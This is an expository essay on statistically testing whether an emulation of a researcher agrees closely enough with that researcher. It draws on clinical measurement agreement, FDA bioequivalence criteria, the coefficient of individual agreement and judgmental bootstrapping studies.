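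Anyone who builds an emulation of a living researcher can collect the missing data, but the researcher should answer the questions twice before seeing any of the emulation's answers. Otherwise those answers might influence the researcher's second set, making the researcher appear to agree with the emulation more than they really do. Similarly, examiners marked scripts differently when the first marker's comments were still on them.

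## Turning within-person spread into a test for an emulated researcher

Even when a researcher and an emulation have scored the same proposals, the researcher on two occasions, a laboratory still needs a rule for deciding whether the emulation is close enough. Doctors face a similar decision when they consider replacing an instrument, as do drug regulators when a company wants to sell a generic drug. Statisticians in both fields have written rules that depend on how much repeated measurements of the same person differ.

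### Comparing two instruments

Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, explain how to compare two instruments when nobody knows the true value. In their example, Bland measured how fast each of 17 colleagues and relatives could breathe out, twice with a large meter and twice with a small one.

For each meter, Bland and Altman calculated a repeatability coefficient, which is the same quantity as the tolerance band of 1.85 points in the first section. If one person's readings have a standard deviation of *s*,

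repeatability coefficient = 1.96 × √2 × *s* ≈ 2.77*s*

To compare the meters with each other, they used the limits of agreement, a range that should contain 95% of the differences between the two instruments:

limits of agreement = average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

The repeatability coefficients were 43 litres per minute for the large meter and 56 for the small one. The limits of agreement between the two meters were about −80 and +76, too far apart for clinical use. Their readings still had a correlation of 0.94, because people's lungs differ so much that almost any two meters would rank them similarly.

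On average the meters differed by only 2 litres per minute. Their repeat noise explains less than half of the variance in the differences between them, so the small meter probably read consistently high for some people and low for others. This is a rough estimate from only 17 people. An emulation could easily have the same fault. For example, it could be as severe as the researcher on average but overrate proofs and underrate experiments.

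Bland and Altman say that poor repeatability limits how closely two instruments can agree, but that doctors have to judge separately how large a difference they can tolerate, ideally before the comparison. A difference of 10 litres per minute between an old meter and a new one wouldn't affect treatment, but one of 100 probably would, however erratic the old meter was. Similarly, a researcher's inconsistency may explain a three-point gap between the researcher and the emulation without making that gap harmless.

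There is also no special reason to use 95%. *Measures of Reliability in Sports Medicine and Science* (Hopkins, 2000) argues that this level is too strict for deciding whether an athlete has improved between two tests. A gain of half the band already means odds of about five to one that the improvement is real. Requiring such strong evidence of a difference makes the band lenient for accepting an emulation. If the band is ±2.77 points and an emulation scores a proposal 1.4 points above the researcher, the band accepts the score even though, if nothing else is known about the emulation, the odds are about five to one that its typical score for that proposal is too high.

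### Testing generic drugs

A generic drug is bioequivalent to the original if it delivers about the same amount of active ingredient to the blood at about the same rate. In a typical study, volunteers take the two products far enough apart for the first to leave the body.

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), describes the usual test. Investigators calculate the ratio of the average amounts that the two products deliver, and the 90% confidence interval for that ratio has to fall between 80% and 125%. The company therefore has to prove that the products are similar, and if it tests too few volunteers, the interval is too wide and the drug fails.

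A tolerance band reverses the burden of proof, because an emulation passes unless someone finds a large difference. Suppose a researcher and an emulation both score ten proposals with a standard deviation of 1 point, and their averages are identical. The 90% confidence interval for the average difference would still be −0.82 to +0.82. The laboratory would have no evidence of bias, but it couldn't rule out a bias of half a point.

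The average test ignores how much each person's response varies. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) therefore also described individual bioequivalence, which is very close to the idea of a tolerance band. It compares the difference between the generic and the original in one person with the difference between two doses of the original in that person. Barnhart, Kosinski and Haber, in *Assessing Individual Agreement*, give the criterion as

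(average of (T − R)² − average of (R − R′)²) / σ_R² ≤ 2.49

T is a person's response to the generic (on a logarithmic scale), R and R′ are the same person's responses to two doses of the original, and σ_R is the standard deviation of those repeated responses. If the errors are independent, the left side equals

(bias² + σ_D² + σ_T² − σ_R²) / σ_R²

σ_T is the generic's within-person standard deviation, and σ_D measures how much the gap between the drugs varies from person to person. The small meter reads high for some people and low for others, which would increase σ_D. The limit of 2.49 allows for a 25% difference in averages plus a small amount of extra variance.

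One weakness is that lower noise can make up for bias, because σ_T² and bias² are in the same sum. If a researcher's scores have a standard deviation of 1, an emulation with the same noise can be wrong by up to 1.58 points on every proposal and still pass. An emulation with no noise can be wrong by up to 1.87 points.

The 2022 draft says that regulators do not currently use individual bioequivalence. For highly variable drugs, which it defines as those where σ_R is at least 0.294, it recommends a test that scales only the average difference:

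(μ_T − μ_R)² / σ_R² < (ln 1.25 / 0.25)² ≈ 0.80

Here μ_T and μ_R are the average responses to the two products. The test must hold with 95% confidence. It allows the averages to differ by up to about 0.89 times the within-person standard deviation, so the limits are wider for drugs whose responses vary more within a person. According to a 2025 lecture by BEBAC, a bioequivalence consultancy, the ordinary test needs very large samples for these drugs. This is one reason regulators consider wider limits.

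### Why regulators also cap the average difference

If σ_R is 0.5, the scaled test allows a ratio of up to 1.25², or 1.56. A generic that delivered 50% more of the drug on average could therefore pass. To prevent this, the FDA's draft also requires the observed ratio to be between 80% and 125%, however variable the original is.

When a patient takes the original drug every day, the amount that reaches the blood is too high on some days and too low on others, but these differences largely cancel over a month. A patient on the generic gets about 50% more over the whole month. Day-to-day variation is therefore a poor justification for a lasting difference of the same size, which is why there is a cap. The FDA says the limits of 80% and 125% reflect a clinical judgment about which products should be kept off the market, so the cap is based on consequences rather than the drug's variability.

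Regulators elsewhere also limit the widening. According to BEBAC, most authorities that scale the limits stop at about 70% and 143%, Canada's stops at 66.7% and 150%, and all of them also constrain the observed average. An international rule for highly variable drugs is still being drafted, and FDA slides estimate that the next formal step will come in June 2027. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026) replaced the 2001 guidance in May and covers scaled tests for these drugs.

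For drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, small differences in dose can cause serious harm. In the 2022 draft, a generic version of such a drug has to pass both the scaled test and the ordinary test. Investigators also have to show that the generic's within-person standard deviation is less than 2.5 times the original's. So regulators do not let a wide band replace the fixed limits where mistakes are most dangerous.

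### The coefficient of individual agreement

Barnhart and colleagues turned the individual criterion into a ratio that also works for instruments and human observers:

coefficient of individual agreement = average of (R − R′)² / average of (T − R)²

For an emulation, the coefficient is the researcher's average squared retest difference divided by the average squared difference between the emulation and the researcher. A value of 1 means the emulation differs from the researcher as much as the researcher differs from themselves. The FDA's old limit of 2.49 corresponds to a coefficient of 2 / (2.49 + 2), or 0.445, which Barnhart and colleagues suggest as a pass mark. They add that it may be too strict for some measurements and that 0.4 might be reasonable for systolic blood pressure.

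Unlike a correlation, the coefficient does not rise automatically when the cases vary more. Barnhart and colleagues reanalysed a study in which investigators measured 29 people's knee angles three times with a manual instrument and three times with an electronic one. The intraclass correlation was 0.96, but the coefficient was only 0.25, because readings from the two instruments differed by much more than the small differences between repeat readings from the same instrument.

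The result also depends on whose noise sets the standard. In another example, Barnhart and colleagues compared two kinds of magnetic resonance scan with conventional X-ray angiography for measuring blocked neck arteries. The scans failed to match the X-ray method when its noise set the standard, but agreed with it satisfactorily when the researchers treated the three methods as equals and used their average noise. On the left artery, the scans had about four times the variance of the X-ray method, which raised the average and loosened the standard.

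An emulation could benefit in the same way. Suppose its scores are right on average but have a standard deviation of 3, compared with the researcher's 1. The version that treats the two as equals gives the emulation a perfect 1, but with the researcher as the reference, it gets 2 / (9 + 1), or 0.2, and fails. A laboratory should therefore use only the researcher's own spread.

A pass mark of 0.445 may also be too low to show that an emulation resembles a particular person. If two experts are equally noisy, the expected coefficient between them is the share of their disagreement that comes from occasion noise. That share was roughly 70% to 80% for pathologists, so a typical colleague would pass. For the scientists who rated published papers it was at most about a third, so a typical colleague would fail. A laboratory could therefore set the pass mark above the coefficients of several of the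 researcher's colleagues.

### Six emulations of the same researcher

Suppose a researcher's scores have a standard deviation of 1, so 95% of retest differences are within ±2.77 points. The table compares six possible emulations of this researcher, assuming normally distributed noise.

| Emulation | Scores within ±2.77 points of the researcher's | Coefficient of individual agreement | Average offset |
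|---|---|---|---|
| Same noise, right on average for every proposal | 95% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Same noise, 1 point too high on every proposal | 89% | 0.67 | 1 |
| No noise, always the researcher's typical score | 99% | 2.00 | 0 |
| No noise, 1 point too high on every proposal | 96% | 1.00 | 1 |
| Same noise, 1 point too high on half the proposals and 1 too low on the rest | 89% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Same noise, 5 points too high on one proposal in 100 | 94% | 0.89 | 0.05 |

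The emulation in the second row differs from the researcher by 1 point plus the noise of two scorings. Its average squared difference is 3, with 1 from the offset and 1 from the noise in each scoring. The researcher's retest has an average squared difference of 2, so the emulation's coefficient is 2/3. On any one proposal, the emulation's error is hard to distinguish from the researcher's inconsistency. But the average difference over 100 proposals has a standard error of √2/10, or 0.14 points, so the offset is about seven standard errors from zero.

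The offset is seven standard errors from zero if the researcher's slips are independent. If mood instead shifted all of an afternoon's scores together, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points across afternoons, the offset would be only about three standard errors from zero with all 100 proposals scored in one afternoon, and about six with the proposals spread over ten afternoons.

The third emulation scores 2 because its average squared difference from the researcher is 1, half that of the researcher's retest. Barnhart and colleagues note that scores above 1 are possible but expect them to be unusual, since an established method is normally less noisy than its replacement. An emulation, however, is likely to be less noisy than the researcher.

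The fourth emulation is the most misleading. It rates every proposal one point too high, but its lack of noise makes up for this bias, so a laboratory using either measure would conclude that it is as good as the researcher.

All six emulations pass the mark of 0.445. A limit on the average offset, such as the FDA's 0.89 standard deviations, would reject the second and fourth but accept the fifth, whose errors cancel, and the sixth, whose errors are rare. The FDA's limit is meant for blood concentrations, so a laboratory would have to choose its own.

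### Errors that add up over a project

In a research project, each answer affects the next, and small consistent errors can add up to more than any tolerance band for single answers would suggest.

Suppose the researcher estimates how many days each of 100 steps in a project will take, with a standard deviation of one day per step from occasion to occasion. If the researcher estimated all the steps again on another occasion, the two totals would probably be within 28 days of each other, because most of the errors would cancel. An emulation that adds one day to every step would overestimate the total by about 100 days. After only eight steps, its expected error on the total would be larger than the band for that total, although 89% of its estimates for individual steps would be within the bands for those steps.

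Some errors do not add up so smoothly, because one wrong choice can send a project in a direction the researcher would never have taken. If an emulation makes such a choice at 1% of steps, independently, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. A comparison of single decisions would still show that the researcher might have made at least 99% of its choices. The researcher might notice the mistake and go back, which would make the 63% figure too pessimistic, but they have fewer chances to do so when the emulation runs without supervision.

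### Rare decisions

A few of a researcher's decisions matter far more than a normal score, such as whether to stop an experiment that could harm people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are dangerous and the researcher would always reject them. An emulation that approved all ten would lose only one percentage point of agreement, well inside any band based on the researcher's inconsistency about the other 990. The researcher has no occasion noise on the ten, so the band for them should be zero.

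Random sampling would often miss dangerous proposals. If one proposal in 100 is dangerous, a sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none. To be 95% confident that an emulation wrongly approves fewer than 1% of dangerous proposals, a laboratory would need to test it on about 300 of them without a mistake. Most laboratories would have to write many of those cases themselves, and an emulation might treat invented cases differently from real ones.

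The type of disagreement matters too. When fingerprint examiners changed a decision, they nearly always moved into or out of "no conclusion". An emulation could disagree with its examiner as often as the examiner disagreed with themselves, but do it by declaring matches between prints from different fingers. Its agreement rate would look normal, so the laboratory should also compare which answers were changed and what they were changed to.

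### What a better test would include

A laboratory could keep the tolerance band to catch single answers that are obviously wrong, and add tests for the errors it misses.

The most important addition is a fixed limit on lasting differences between the emulation and the researcher. Before seeing any of the emulation's scores, the laboratory would decide how large an average difference would change its decisions, say half a point. It would then require the 90% confidence interval for that difference to lie entirely within ±0.5, much as regulators set limits for generic drugs. With a standard deviation of 1 for both the researcher and the emulation, an unbiased emulation would need about 70 proposals to have an 80% chance of passing. A limit of a quarter of a point would require four times as many.

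The laboratory can reduce that number because the emulation can easily score each proposal many times. Averaging these scores removes the emulation's noise, and about 35 proposals would be enough if it made no other errors. The test would then measure the bias of the average score, so the laboratory would still have to check single answers separately.

The laboratory should run the same test on each kind of proposal where it suspects a bias, because the fifth emulation in the table would pass an overall test. But a perfect emulation with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests would pass all ten only about 11% of the time. Raising that to about 90% would take around 140 proposals of each kind, so the laboratory should probably choose two or three kinds in advance and use the rest of its data to look for surprises.

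The laboratory should also run the emulation on long sequences of decisions and compare the results, such as the total cost or the list of funded projects. The researcher's retests can provide the band for a total, but only if they span enough days to show how much of the researcher's noise cancels out. The rare decisions need a separate set of cases and a limit on failures, which should be zero for the worst mistakes.

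Finally, the test could compare the spread of the emulation's repeated answers with that of the researcher's. Regulators do this for narrow therapeutic index drugs, but only to check that the generic is not much more variable than the original. A similar one-sided limit would suit a laboratory that wants reliable scores, since an emulation that varies less than the researcher would pass.

### Problems the researcher has never answered

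An emulation is most useful for problems that the researcher has not looked at, and those have no retest. If the researcher answers a new problem once, the laboratory can compare that answer with the emulation's, but it has to take the width of the tolerance band from problems that the researcher has answered twice.

The within-person standard deviation is better to borrow than a correlation, because a correlation changes with the mix of cases. Hopkins points out that the standard deviation often applies to people who were not in the study. For a researcher, the equivalent is applying it to other proposals. But Hopkins warns that in sport it usually grows with the size of the measurement. One athlete's power output varied by 4.4 watts around an average of 379, and a stronger athlete's by 6.1 watts around 453, which are almost the same in percentage terms (1.2% and 1.3%).

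Bland and Altman recommend plotting the differences between measurements against their average to see whether the differences grow with the size of the measurement, and taking logarithms if they grow in proportion to it. The limits are then ratios. For two ways of measuring how fast the heart muscle shortens, one reading was between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other in about 95% of cases. A researcher's estimates of cost or time would probably need a ratio band too, so that an estimate of 200 days gets a wider band than an estimate of 10 days.

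For scores on a fixed scale, difficulty is likely to matter more than size, because experts are least consistent on borderline cases. Suppose the researcher rescored 60 proposals, and the standard deviation was 0.5 for the 30 easy ones and 1.3 for the 30 hard ones. Pooling them gives a band of about ±2.7 points, while separate bands would be ±1.4 for easy proposals and ±3.6 for hard ones. An emulation that was two points wrong on an easy proposal would therefore pass under the pooled band but fail under the separate one. Splitting the proposals also makes each estimate less certain. With only 30 repeated proposals, the band for the hard ones could plausibly be from ±2.7 to ±4.5.

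The emulation should not rate the difficulty of a new problem, because a high rating would widen its own band. The researcher could rate it instead, before seeing the emulation's answer. The laboratory could then test the borrowed bands on problems that do have retests. It would set aside 40 of these, predict the band for each from the others, and count how many of the researcher's second answers fall outside. If the bands are right, about two should, and there is only about one chance in 70 that six or more would, so a count that high would suggest that the bands are too narrow.

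Borrowing from colleagues is riskier. Barnhart and colleagues did something like this with blood pressure readings from 228 people, each measured once by a digital device and once by each of three human observers. They treated the three human readings as repeats by a single observer, because in other data two experienced observers had disagreed with each other no more than with their own repeat readings. Reviewers who score proposals differ in severity and taste, so treating their scores as repeats would make the band much too wide. With the noise figures in the first section, it would grow from 1.85 points to about 4.7.

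Even people doing the same routine work can have very different tolerance bands. In *Reproducibility and repeatability of 18F-(2S, 4R)-4-fluoroglutamine PET imaging in preclinical oncology models*, a 2025 study of tumour scans, the repeatability coefficients of three analysts were 0.16, 0.35 and 0.49. The limits of agreement between the first two analysts extended 0.27 either side of their average difference. That is narrower than the second analyst's band but wider than the first's, so whether the two could replace each other depends on whose band is the standard.

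If the researcher never answers the new problem, the laboratory has nothing to compare with the emulation's answer. It can only assume that the emulation's errors will be about as large as they were on similar problems. That assumption is weakest in a new field, where the researcher's past answers are least useful to the emulation and the laboratory has the fewest cases to check.

### Open-ended answers

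A band is a range of distances, so a laboratory can't set one for research plans or written comments until it has decided how to measure the distance between two of them. Haber and Barnhart, in *A general approach to evaluating agreement between two observers or methods*, allow for different measures by using what they call a disagreement function, which gives the size of the disagreement between any two measurements of the same subject. Squared difference is one choice. Their paper covers numerical measurements, but the same ratio would work for text if someone could supply the function:

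agreement = average disagreement between the researcher's own versions / average disagreement between the emulation's version and the researcher's

The FDA's 2022 draft has an example in which the outputs are whole curves instead of single numbers. Some drugs consist of particles of many sizes, and a graph of the sizes can have several peaks that no simple summary describes. Investigators calculate the average graph for the original drug. They measure how far each sample of the original and the generic is from that average using the Earth Mover's Distance, which is roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. A statistical test compares the two sets of distances.

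If a laboratory compared a researcher's plans and an emulation's plans with the average of the researcher's plans, the emulation would be at a disadvantage, because each of the researcher's plans pulls the average towards itself. If the laboratory had three of the researcher's plans and could average them, a perfect emulation's expected squared distance from the average would be twice the researcher's. The laboratory could remove this disadvantage by comparing each of the researcher's plans with the average of the others, and each of the emulation's plans with an average of the same number of the researcher's plans.

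The other problem is that distance has no direction. Suppose the researcher gives a proposal a 4 half the time and a 6 the other half, while the emulation always gives it a 6. Every score is one point from the researcher's average of 5, so the distances are identical, even though the emulation is always a point too high. With scores, the laboratory can catch this by averaging the signed differences. Plans have no signed difference, so the laboratory would need a line-up like the one suggested for Dennett's answers, which is possible for short questions but rarely for a whole plan. Readers who saw two of the researcher's answers and one from the emulation would pick out the emulation's a third of the time by guessing. If they succeeded on clearly more than 43 of 100 questions, the emulation's answers would differ from the researcher's in some recognisable way.

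As with comments on a proposal, the width of the band depends largely on which differences count. A measure that compared only the final recommendations would pass an emulation even if the researcher would reject its reasons. One way to choose a measure is to collect plans from colleagues too, and prefer one that puts the researcher's two versions close together and the colleagues' plans further away. The laboratory should choose the measure before it sees any of the emulation's plans. Otherwise it could pick, even by accident, the one that makes the emulation look best.

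If people judge the distances, their noise makes an emulation look better than it is. For the emulation with a coefficient of 2/3, the average squared distances are 2 and 3. If the judges' noise adds 2 to both, the coefficient becomes 4/5, and if it adds 6, 8/9. A laboratory that used careless judges would find nearly every emulation about as close to the researcher as the researcher's own second attempt. The laboratory could estimate this noise by having the judges rate some pairs twice, then subtract it from both distances before dividing.

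## Whether an emulation should copy the variation or remove it

The researcher in the first section gave proposal H a 6 one month and an 8 the next. An emulation could give H a 7 every time, or a 6 on some runs and an 8 on others. It could also give the score the researcher would settle on after seeing both scores. People have argued for each option, and each argument implies a different use for the researcher's retest.

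### Any answer the person might have given

One argument is that it makes no sense to ask an emulation to match the researcher more closely than the researcher's own scores match each other. The 6 and the 8 are both the researcher's scores, so an emulation that gives either has given the researcher's answer.

The nearest published version of this idea is in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which describes a far more ambitious technology that would scan a particular brain in detail and run a software model of it. Sandberg and Bostrom define a simulation as reproducing a system's outward results and an emulation as also reproducing the internal causes, so they would class an output-level emulation of a researcher as only a simulation. They expect that two emulations of one brain could behave differently from each other and from the original, but within the range expected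 of the original "if it had experienced the same noise or chaos".

Sandberg and Bostrom explain in a footnote why they don't ask for an exact match. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until two copies diverge. Even three neurons can form such a system, so the brain very plausibly contains chaotic dynamics. They suggest that a looser standard may be possible, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's noise. The model would then be "practically indistinguishable from a possible evolution of the original system".

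This supports a tolerance band less than it seems to, because an error smaller than the noise can be undetectable on one occasion but obvious over many. That applies both to an error in a model neuron's firing threshold and to an emulation that rates every proposal one point too high.

The footnote's noise is also narrower than occasion noise. A brain model built from a scan would start in the person's mood at the time of the scan. It would therefore reproduce the effects of a bad night's sleep before the scan, whereas an output-level emulation that sees only the proposal can't.

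Sandberg and Bostrom also require more than staying within the range. They consider an individual brain emulated when the emulation's activity is closer to the original brain's than any other brain's is. The equivalent for a researcher would be an emulation whose answers are closer to the researcher's than any colleague's are.

Another problem with the floor argument is that a possible answer may not be a typical one. Suppose the researcher would give a proposal a 6 on 19 occasions out of 20 and a 9 on the other. An emulation that always gave it a 9 would always give a score the researcher could have given, but it would be a poor copy. The argument is a good reason not to worry about one mismatch, but not a good reason to ignore a pattern of them.

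### Models that outperform their judges

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue nearly the opposite, that people who reduce noise make much better decisions. By that argument, an emulation that copied the researcher's noise would be copying a defect.

The best evidence for this view comes from judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name. An investigator fits an equation to a judge's past judgments, then uses the equation in place of the judge. The equation keeps the judge's usual way of weighing the evidence but drops the day-to-day variation, because it always gives the same output for the same case.

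Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether an equation fitted to an expert's ratings is more accurate than the expert. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. The patients already had diagnoses of either psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg fitted an equation to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses. The psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28 on average, and the equations' predictions at 0.31. Of the 29 equations, 25 did better than the psychologist they were fitted to.

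The equations needed little data. When Goldberg fitted them to about 123 patients and tested them on the other 738, they outperformed their psychologists in 79% of the comparisons. With 86 patients, they did so in 72%. The margins were small, and no equation improved on its psychologist by more than 0.07.

### The lens model equation

Psychologists explain these results with the lens model, in which a judge sees an outcome only through a set of cues, such as the 11 questionnaire scores. One equation predicts the outcome from the cues and another predicts the judge's ratings from the same cues. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, give the relation between them as

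*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

The terms are all correlations:

- *r*ₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcome.
- *R*ₑ is how well the best equation predicts the outcome.
- *R*ₛ is how well the best equation predicts the judge.
- *G* is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, so it is high if the judge weighs the cues correctly.
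- *C* is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge knows something useful that the equation for the judge misses.

The equation that replaces the judge has an accuracy of *G* × *R*ₑ. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ 0.46, *R*ₛ 0.77 and *C* 0.08. Replacing the psychologist removes the factor of 0.77, which raises accuracy by 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or 0.072. It also removes the second term of the formula, which lowers accuracy by 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or 0.046. The net gain is about 0.03, because losing the useful judgment that the equation missed cancels more than half of the benefit of consistency.

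Kaufmann and colleagues describe *R*ₛ as the reliability of the judge's ratings, but it also falls when the equation misses some of the judge's consistent habits. Goldberg says that the correlation between such an equation and a judge's ratings is usually about equal to the judge's reliability. If the typical psychologist's retest reliability was also 0.77, the equation explained 0.77², or 59%, of the variance in the ratings, occasion noise made up 23%, and stable judgment that the equation missed made up the remaining 18%.

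A perfect noise-free emulation would have kept that 18%. By the ceiling formula for scores, its accuracy would have been 0.28/√0.77, or 0.32, barely more than the simple equation's 0.31. Removing noise can't improve a judge's accuracy much if their retest reliability is already fairly high. Goldberg imagines raising a clinician's accuracy from 0.40 to 0.50 without any outcome data. Removing noise could do that by itself only if the clinician's retest reliability were as low as 0.64.

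### How large the gain is for experts

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 judgment tasks. The equations were more accurate than the judges on 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices, mostly students, and 0.03 for experts. The 95% confidence interval for experts was −0.07 to 0.10, so these data don't establish that the equations are more accurate than experts.

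Kaufmann and colleagues also report a much larger average gain of 0.23 after correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies. That figure is too high because they subtracted the judges' uncorrected accuracy of 0.39 from the equations' corrected accuracy of 0.62. Subtracting the judges' corrected accuracy of 0.45 gives a gain of 0.17. Even that is probably too high, because the correction raises *G* to allow for the judges' noise, and fitting an equation to many ratings has already averaged out most of that noise.

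The averages also don't show that the equations did worse than the judges on some tasks. When clinicians estimated patients' IQ scores from summaries of an inkblot test, the equations were less accurate than the clinicians by 0.14 in one group and 0.17 in another. When five students did the same task, the equations were less accurate than the students by 0.19.

### Whose weights produce the gain

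A successful equation hasn't necessarily captured the expert's knowledge and discarded the slips, as Dawes (1979) shows in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He and Bernard Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each of five tasks, fixing only each cue's direction, such as whether a higher test score should raise or lower the prediction. The table gives the average correlation with the outcome.

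| Task | Judges | Equations fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

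Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better on every task. Most of the gain therefore came from applying some sensible rule consistently, rather than from the particular judge. Making better decisions than the researcher is thus no evidence that an emulation resembles the researcher.

Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing what to look at but poor at combining the information. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded their features and rated the overall severity. The severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but an equation using the coded features did predict survival. Similarly, a laboratory could emulate how a researcher rates a proposal's originality, feasibility and so on, then combine those ratings with a fixed rule.

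Whether an equation outperforms the person it models depends heavily on how the inputs are coded. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and the equations modeling them were right about 72%. Dawes calls this the one published exception he knew of to the finding that such equations beat the judges they model. After Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, several of which had very skewed distributions, 72% of the equations beat their officers.

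### What the expert knew beyond the cues

Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average *C* of 0.08 in earlier research and leave the term out of their analysis because it is so small. But in most of these studies the judges read paper profiles that contained only the cues. A psychologist who sees 11 numbers and never meets the patient has little chance to learn anything else about them.

A researcher may give a forty-page proposal a low score after noticing that one of its key assumptions failed in a project ten years ago. An equation built on cues chosen in advance would miss this, and would drop the low score as unexplained variation along with the noise. A language model that reads the whole proposal could keep more of this knowledge, but the same problem arises whenever the researcher relies on knowledge the model lacks. Before removing a surprising score, a laboratory should check whether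 the researcher repeats it, because occasion noise mostly disappears on a retest while the effect of knowledge remains.

### Variation as a way to explore

The case for keeping variation is strongest when the work is producing ideas. Suppose a researcher trying to explain a strange result has a 10% chance of thinking of the right explanation on any occasion, and a 40% chance of thinking of a particular wrong one. A steady emulation would give the wrong explanation every time, however many copies the laboratory ran. Twenty independent runs of an emulation that varied like the researcher would have an 88% chance of producing the right explanation at least once.

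That helps only if someone can recognise the right explanation. Suppose research plans vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the laboratory picks the best of ten. If it can judge quality perfectly, the chosen plan will on average be about 1.5 above the mean. If the noise in its judgments also has a standard deviation of 1, the chosen plan will on average be only about 1.1 above the mean. If it can't judge quality at all, it gains nothing from having ten plans to choose from.

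Variation also does little to correct the researcher's consistent mistakes. Goldberg quotes a warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception, an equation fitted to their judgments will reproduce it. An emulation with the researcher's noise would reproduce it too, because its answers would vary around the same wrong belief. Adding another person's judgment is more likely to help. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the accuracy was 0.35, compared with the 0.32 estimated above for one psychologist without noise. This fits the finding that averaging one person's repeated estimates is hardly ever better than averaging two people's.

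Even where variation helps, there is no reason to expect the researcher's own amount to be the right one, because it reflects tiredness, mood and whatever they read that morning, and nobody chose it as a way to search for ideas. If a wider spread doesn't lower the average quality of the plans, doubling the spread doubles the gain from picking the best plan.

Copying the variation is dangerous when a single wrong answer can cause harm. Suppose the researcher would wrongly approve a hazardous experiment on 2% of occasions. If 50 copies with the researcher's noise each considered the experiment independently, and one approval were enough to start it, the chance that at least one would approve it is 64%. An emulation that always gave the researcher's usual answer would refuse every time. A laboratory could therefore let an emulation vary when it proposes ideas, but have it give the researcher's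 usual answer when it decides whether to approve them.

### Answers the person would take back

A tolerance band may also be too lenient, because it includes answers that the researcher would withdraw on reflection. Suppose the researcher looks at both scores for proposal H and says the 8 was a mistake, because they had overlooked that the project needs data nobody has. An ordinary retest would still count the 8 as part of the researcher's normal range.

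A few such slips can account for much of the band. Suppose 90% of the researcher's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 around the typical score, and the other 10% are slips with a standard deviation of 1.5. The overall variance is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 2.25 = 0.45, and half of it comes from the slips. This gives the familiar standard deviation of 0.67 and a band of 1.85 points. Without the slips, the band would be about 1.4 points.

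Linda Dudycha and James Naylor gave some support to this objection in 1966. According to Goldberg, they concluded that people tend to find correct strategies but "fail to use their own strategy with any great consistency". If so, people would probably disown many of their departures from their strategy.

But a person's reflections can change too. In *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time* (1983), 33 undergraduates rated 50 hypothetical public utility plants and described how they had weighed the evidence, then repeated both tasks two weeks later. Predictions from equations fitted to the ratings were more stable than the ratings themselves, and more stable than predictions based on the weights the students said they used. So a researcher's account of their standards may be a less steady guide than the pattern in their scores.

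Showing someone both of their answers also creates pressure to look consistent. The researcher might settle on a 7 for H without believing that either score was wrong, or withdraw the better answer. Extra thought can teach the researcher something new, in which case the withdrawn answer was reasonable given what they knew at the time.

A laboratory could measure retraction directly after collecting the retests. It would mix 100 of the researcher's earlier answers with 100 of the emulation's, remove the labels, and ask the researcher which ones they would withdraw. If the researcher withdrew 10 of their own and 25 of the emulation's, the difference would be nearly three standard errors from zero, even if every answer had fallen within the tolerance band. Repeating this a month later with some of the same answers would show how stable the withdrawals are.

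### Predicting, standing in for or improving on the person

For Goldberg's psychologists, the best choice depends on the purpose. The table compares four possible replacements for a typical psychologist, again assuming a retest reliability of 0.77. The first and third are hypothetical, and their figures come from the formulas above.

| Replacement | Correlation with the psychologist's ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
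|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy, including the noise | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Equation fitted to the psychologist | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Perfect copy without the noise | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Best equation for the diagnosis | 0.52 | 0.46 |

An emulation without the noise is better for predicting the psychologist's next rating. But a prediction about many answers may need the noise, because an emulation without it can get totals wrong. For example, the model recommended all 100 proposals when the researcher would have recommended about 80. Simulations of survey participants could go wrong in the same way if they vary less than the participants do.

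When an emulation **stands in** for the researcher, others act on its decisions. Copying the researcher's occasional bad judgments doesn't help the laboratory, so the emulation should normally give the researcher's typical answer. It should also report how often the researcher would have answered differently, because answering 7 every time would hide that the researcher wavers over H but is certain about F. Whether the researcher would retract an answer matters most in this use, because they will have to defend what the emulation decides in their name. An emulation that gives answers the researcher would retract is a bad stand-in, even if the researcher sometimes gives those answers too.

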